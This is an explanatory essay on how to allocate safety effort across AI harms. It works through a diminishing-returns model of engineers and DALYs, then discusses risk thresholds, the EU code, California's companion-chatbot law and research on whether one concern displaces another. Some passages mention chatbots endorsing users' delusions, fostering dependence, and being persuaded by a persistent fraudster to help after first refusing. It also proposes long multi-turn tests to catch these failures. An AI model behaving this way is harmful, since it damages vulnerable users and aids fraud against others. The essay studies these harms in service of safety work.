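A burden, weighted or not, measures how large a problem is but not how much one more person could do about it. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask their experts how easy each risk would be to reduce, and they acknowledge that their ranking reflects perceived danger rather than costs and benefits.

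Suppose a company has 100 engineers working on fraud, which costs 100,000 DALYs a year, and four working on dependence and delusions, which cost 10,000. Suppose also that each doubling of either team prevents a further tenth of the original burden. This is a simple way to represent diminishing returns, because the first few people usually take the easiest work. Adding one engineer to a team of *n* then prevents

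0.1 × burden × log₂[(*n* + 1) / *n*].

| Problem | Yearly burden | Current team | Prevented by the next engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 100,000 DALYs | 100 | 144 DALYs |
| Dependence and delusions | 10,000 DALYs | 4 | 322 DALYs |

The next engineer does more than twice as much good on the smaller problem, because so few people work on it, but the advantage shrinks as that team grows. The tenth engineer would prevent 152 DALYs and the eleventh 138, so the company should expand the team to ten people and then go back to hiring for fraud. In this example, the problem with ten times the burden should get a team ten times as large rather than every engineer.

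The next engineer should join the small team if dependence and delusions cause more than about 4,500 DALYs a year, so the manager doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 6,000 or 60,000. The decision depends just as much on how well the work succeeds. If doubling the small team prevented only 4% of the burden instead of 10%, the next engineer would prevent 129 DALYs there and would do more good working on fraud.

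A funder with a fixed sum should compare the harm prevented per dollar instead of per engineer. If an engineer who can work on delusions costs $400,000 a year and one who can work on fraud costs $150,000, a million dollars pays for 2.5 more engineers on delusions or 6.7 more on fraud. By the same formula, the engineers on delusions would prevent roughly 700 DALYs and those on fraud roughly 930, which reverses the order again even though neither burden has changed.

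The calculation should also subtract the harm that others would have prevented anyway. Banks and the police fight fraud too. If they would have prevented 60 of the 144 DALYs without the extra engineer, the company's contribution is 84. Hardly anyone outside the company can retrain its chatbot, so the company would subtract less for delusions. A health ministry, by contrast, can pay for treatment but can't change the model.

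For nearly all the risks, the Delphi panel rated governments and the developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible for addressing them. It rated users and other affected people as the most vulnerable but at most moderately responsible. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". Saeri and colleagues see a moral hazard here. A developer that slows down to make its product safer pays for the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people. A company that counts only the harm that costs it money will put too few people on problems that its users bear without complaining.

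### How companies and legislators weigh the harms now

AI companies' risk frameworks mostly start from a severity threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets one at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework* set it at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That version also reserved its closest tracking for risks that met several criteria, including that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". Dependence builds up over months rather than instantly, and many people recover from it. Suicide is irremediable, but it would meet that version's severity threshold only if the company added up deaths from thousands of separate conversations.

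Thresholds make sense for triggering drastic measures, such as withholding a model, which a company can't take for every problem. They are a poor way to divide a budget, because a threshold of 50 deaths gives no weight to a harm that kills 49 people and full weight to one that kills 51. The Delphi scale has wide bands, but its five-year horizon at least allows deaths from separate conversations to be added together.

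The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to always assess the same four dangers as OpenAI's governance framework, which include cyber offence but not mental health. They must also look for other systemic risks, and the code's examples include risks to public mental health. A company therefore has to consider whether its chatbot could damage mental health on a large scale, but it has more discretion in judging that risk than in judging the risk of cyberattacks.

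Laws on companion chatbots target particular users and particular failures. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and to refer users at risk to crisis services. Operators must also remind known minors at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. None of these duties depends on an estimate of how many people chatbots harm. Acting without such an estimate is easier to defend for a reminder, which imposes little burden, than it would be for a ban.

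The same law will produce some evidence, because from July 2027 operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because more users are in distress or because a company gets better at detecting distress. It also counts referrals rather than injuries. Changes in the referral rate would be easier to interpret if operators also reported how many users they have and kept their detection methods unchanged for a while.

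### Whether one concern displaces another

Some people who work on AI fear that attention to one danger comes at the expense of others. Their usual complaint is that talk of human extinction distracts from harms already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which already worried them much more.

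This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, but weaker evidence about safety budgets. Reading a few headlines is different from following months of news coverage. Respondents can say they are "very concerned" about every risk on a list, but the time an engineer spends on one risk is not available for another. The main result also concerns whether talk of catastrophe displaces concern about present harms, while a laboratory that assigns staff to chatbot harms may worry that doing so will displace concern about catastrophe.

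EPA's history shows how new priorities can displace old ones inside an institution. Congress gave the agency many new duties in the 1980s, but its inflation-adjusted operating budget was about $1.7 billion in 1991, no larger than in 1979, and had been as low as $1.0 billion in 1983. The agency had to fund old and new duties from the same money. If public concern about chatbots leads a company to hire more safety staff, its other work need not suffer, but cybersecurity will suffer if the company moves people from there instead. Outsiders could tell which had happened if companies published the number of staff assigned to each risk before and after a major lawsuit or a new law.

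Displacement matters less when one piece of work reduces several risks. Saeri and colleagues point out that changing a model can in principle do this, because the same model may help with a cyberattack, write disinformation and talk to a lonely teenager. For example, tests that run for hundreds of messages could show whether a chatbot starts to endorse delusions and whether a persistent fraudster can get it to help after it has refused.

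Separate priority lists can miss the value of such work. Suppose that in the company with two teams, an engineer building these longer tests would prevent 200 DALYs from delusions and 140 from fraud. The delusions team would reject the project because its next engineer could prevent 322 DALYs on other work. The fraud team would also reject it because its next engineer could prevent 144. Yet the project would prevent 340 DALYs in all, more than either team's first choice, and someone would have to be responsible for both lists to notice this.

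A fix that addresses several risks can also create new problems. A system that scans every conversation for signs of danger might identify both a suicidal user and someone planning an attack, but it would also give the company a record of which users had confided that they were suicidal. Loss of privacy is one of the 24 risks on the Delphi list.
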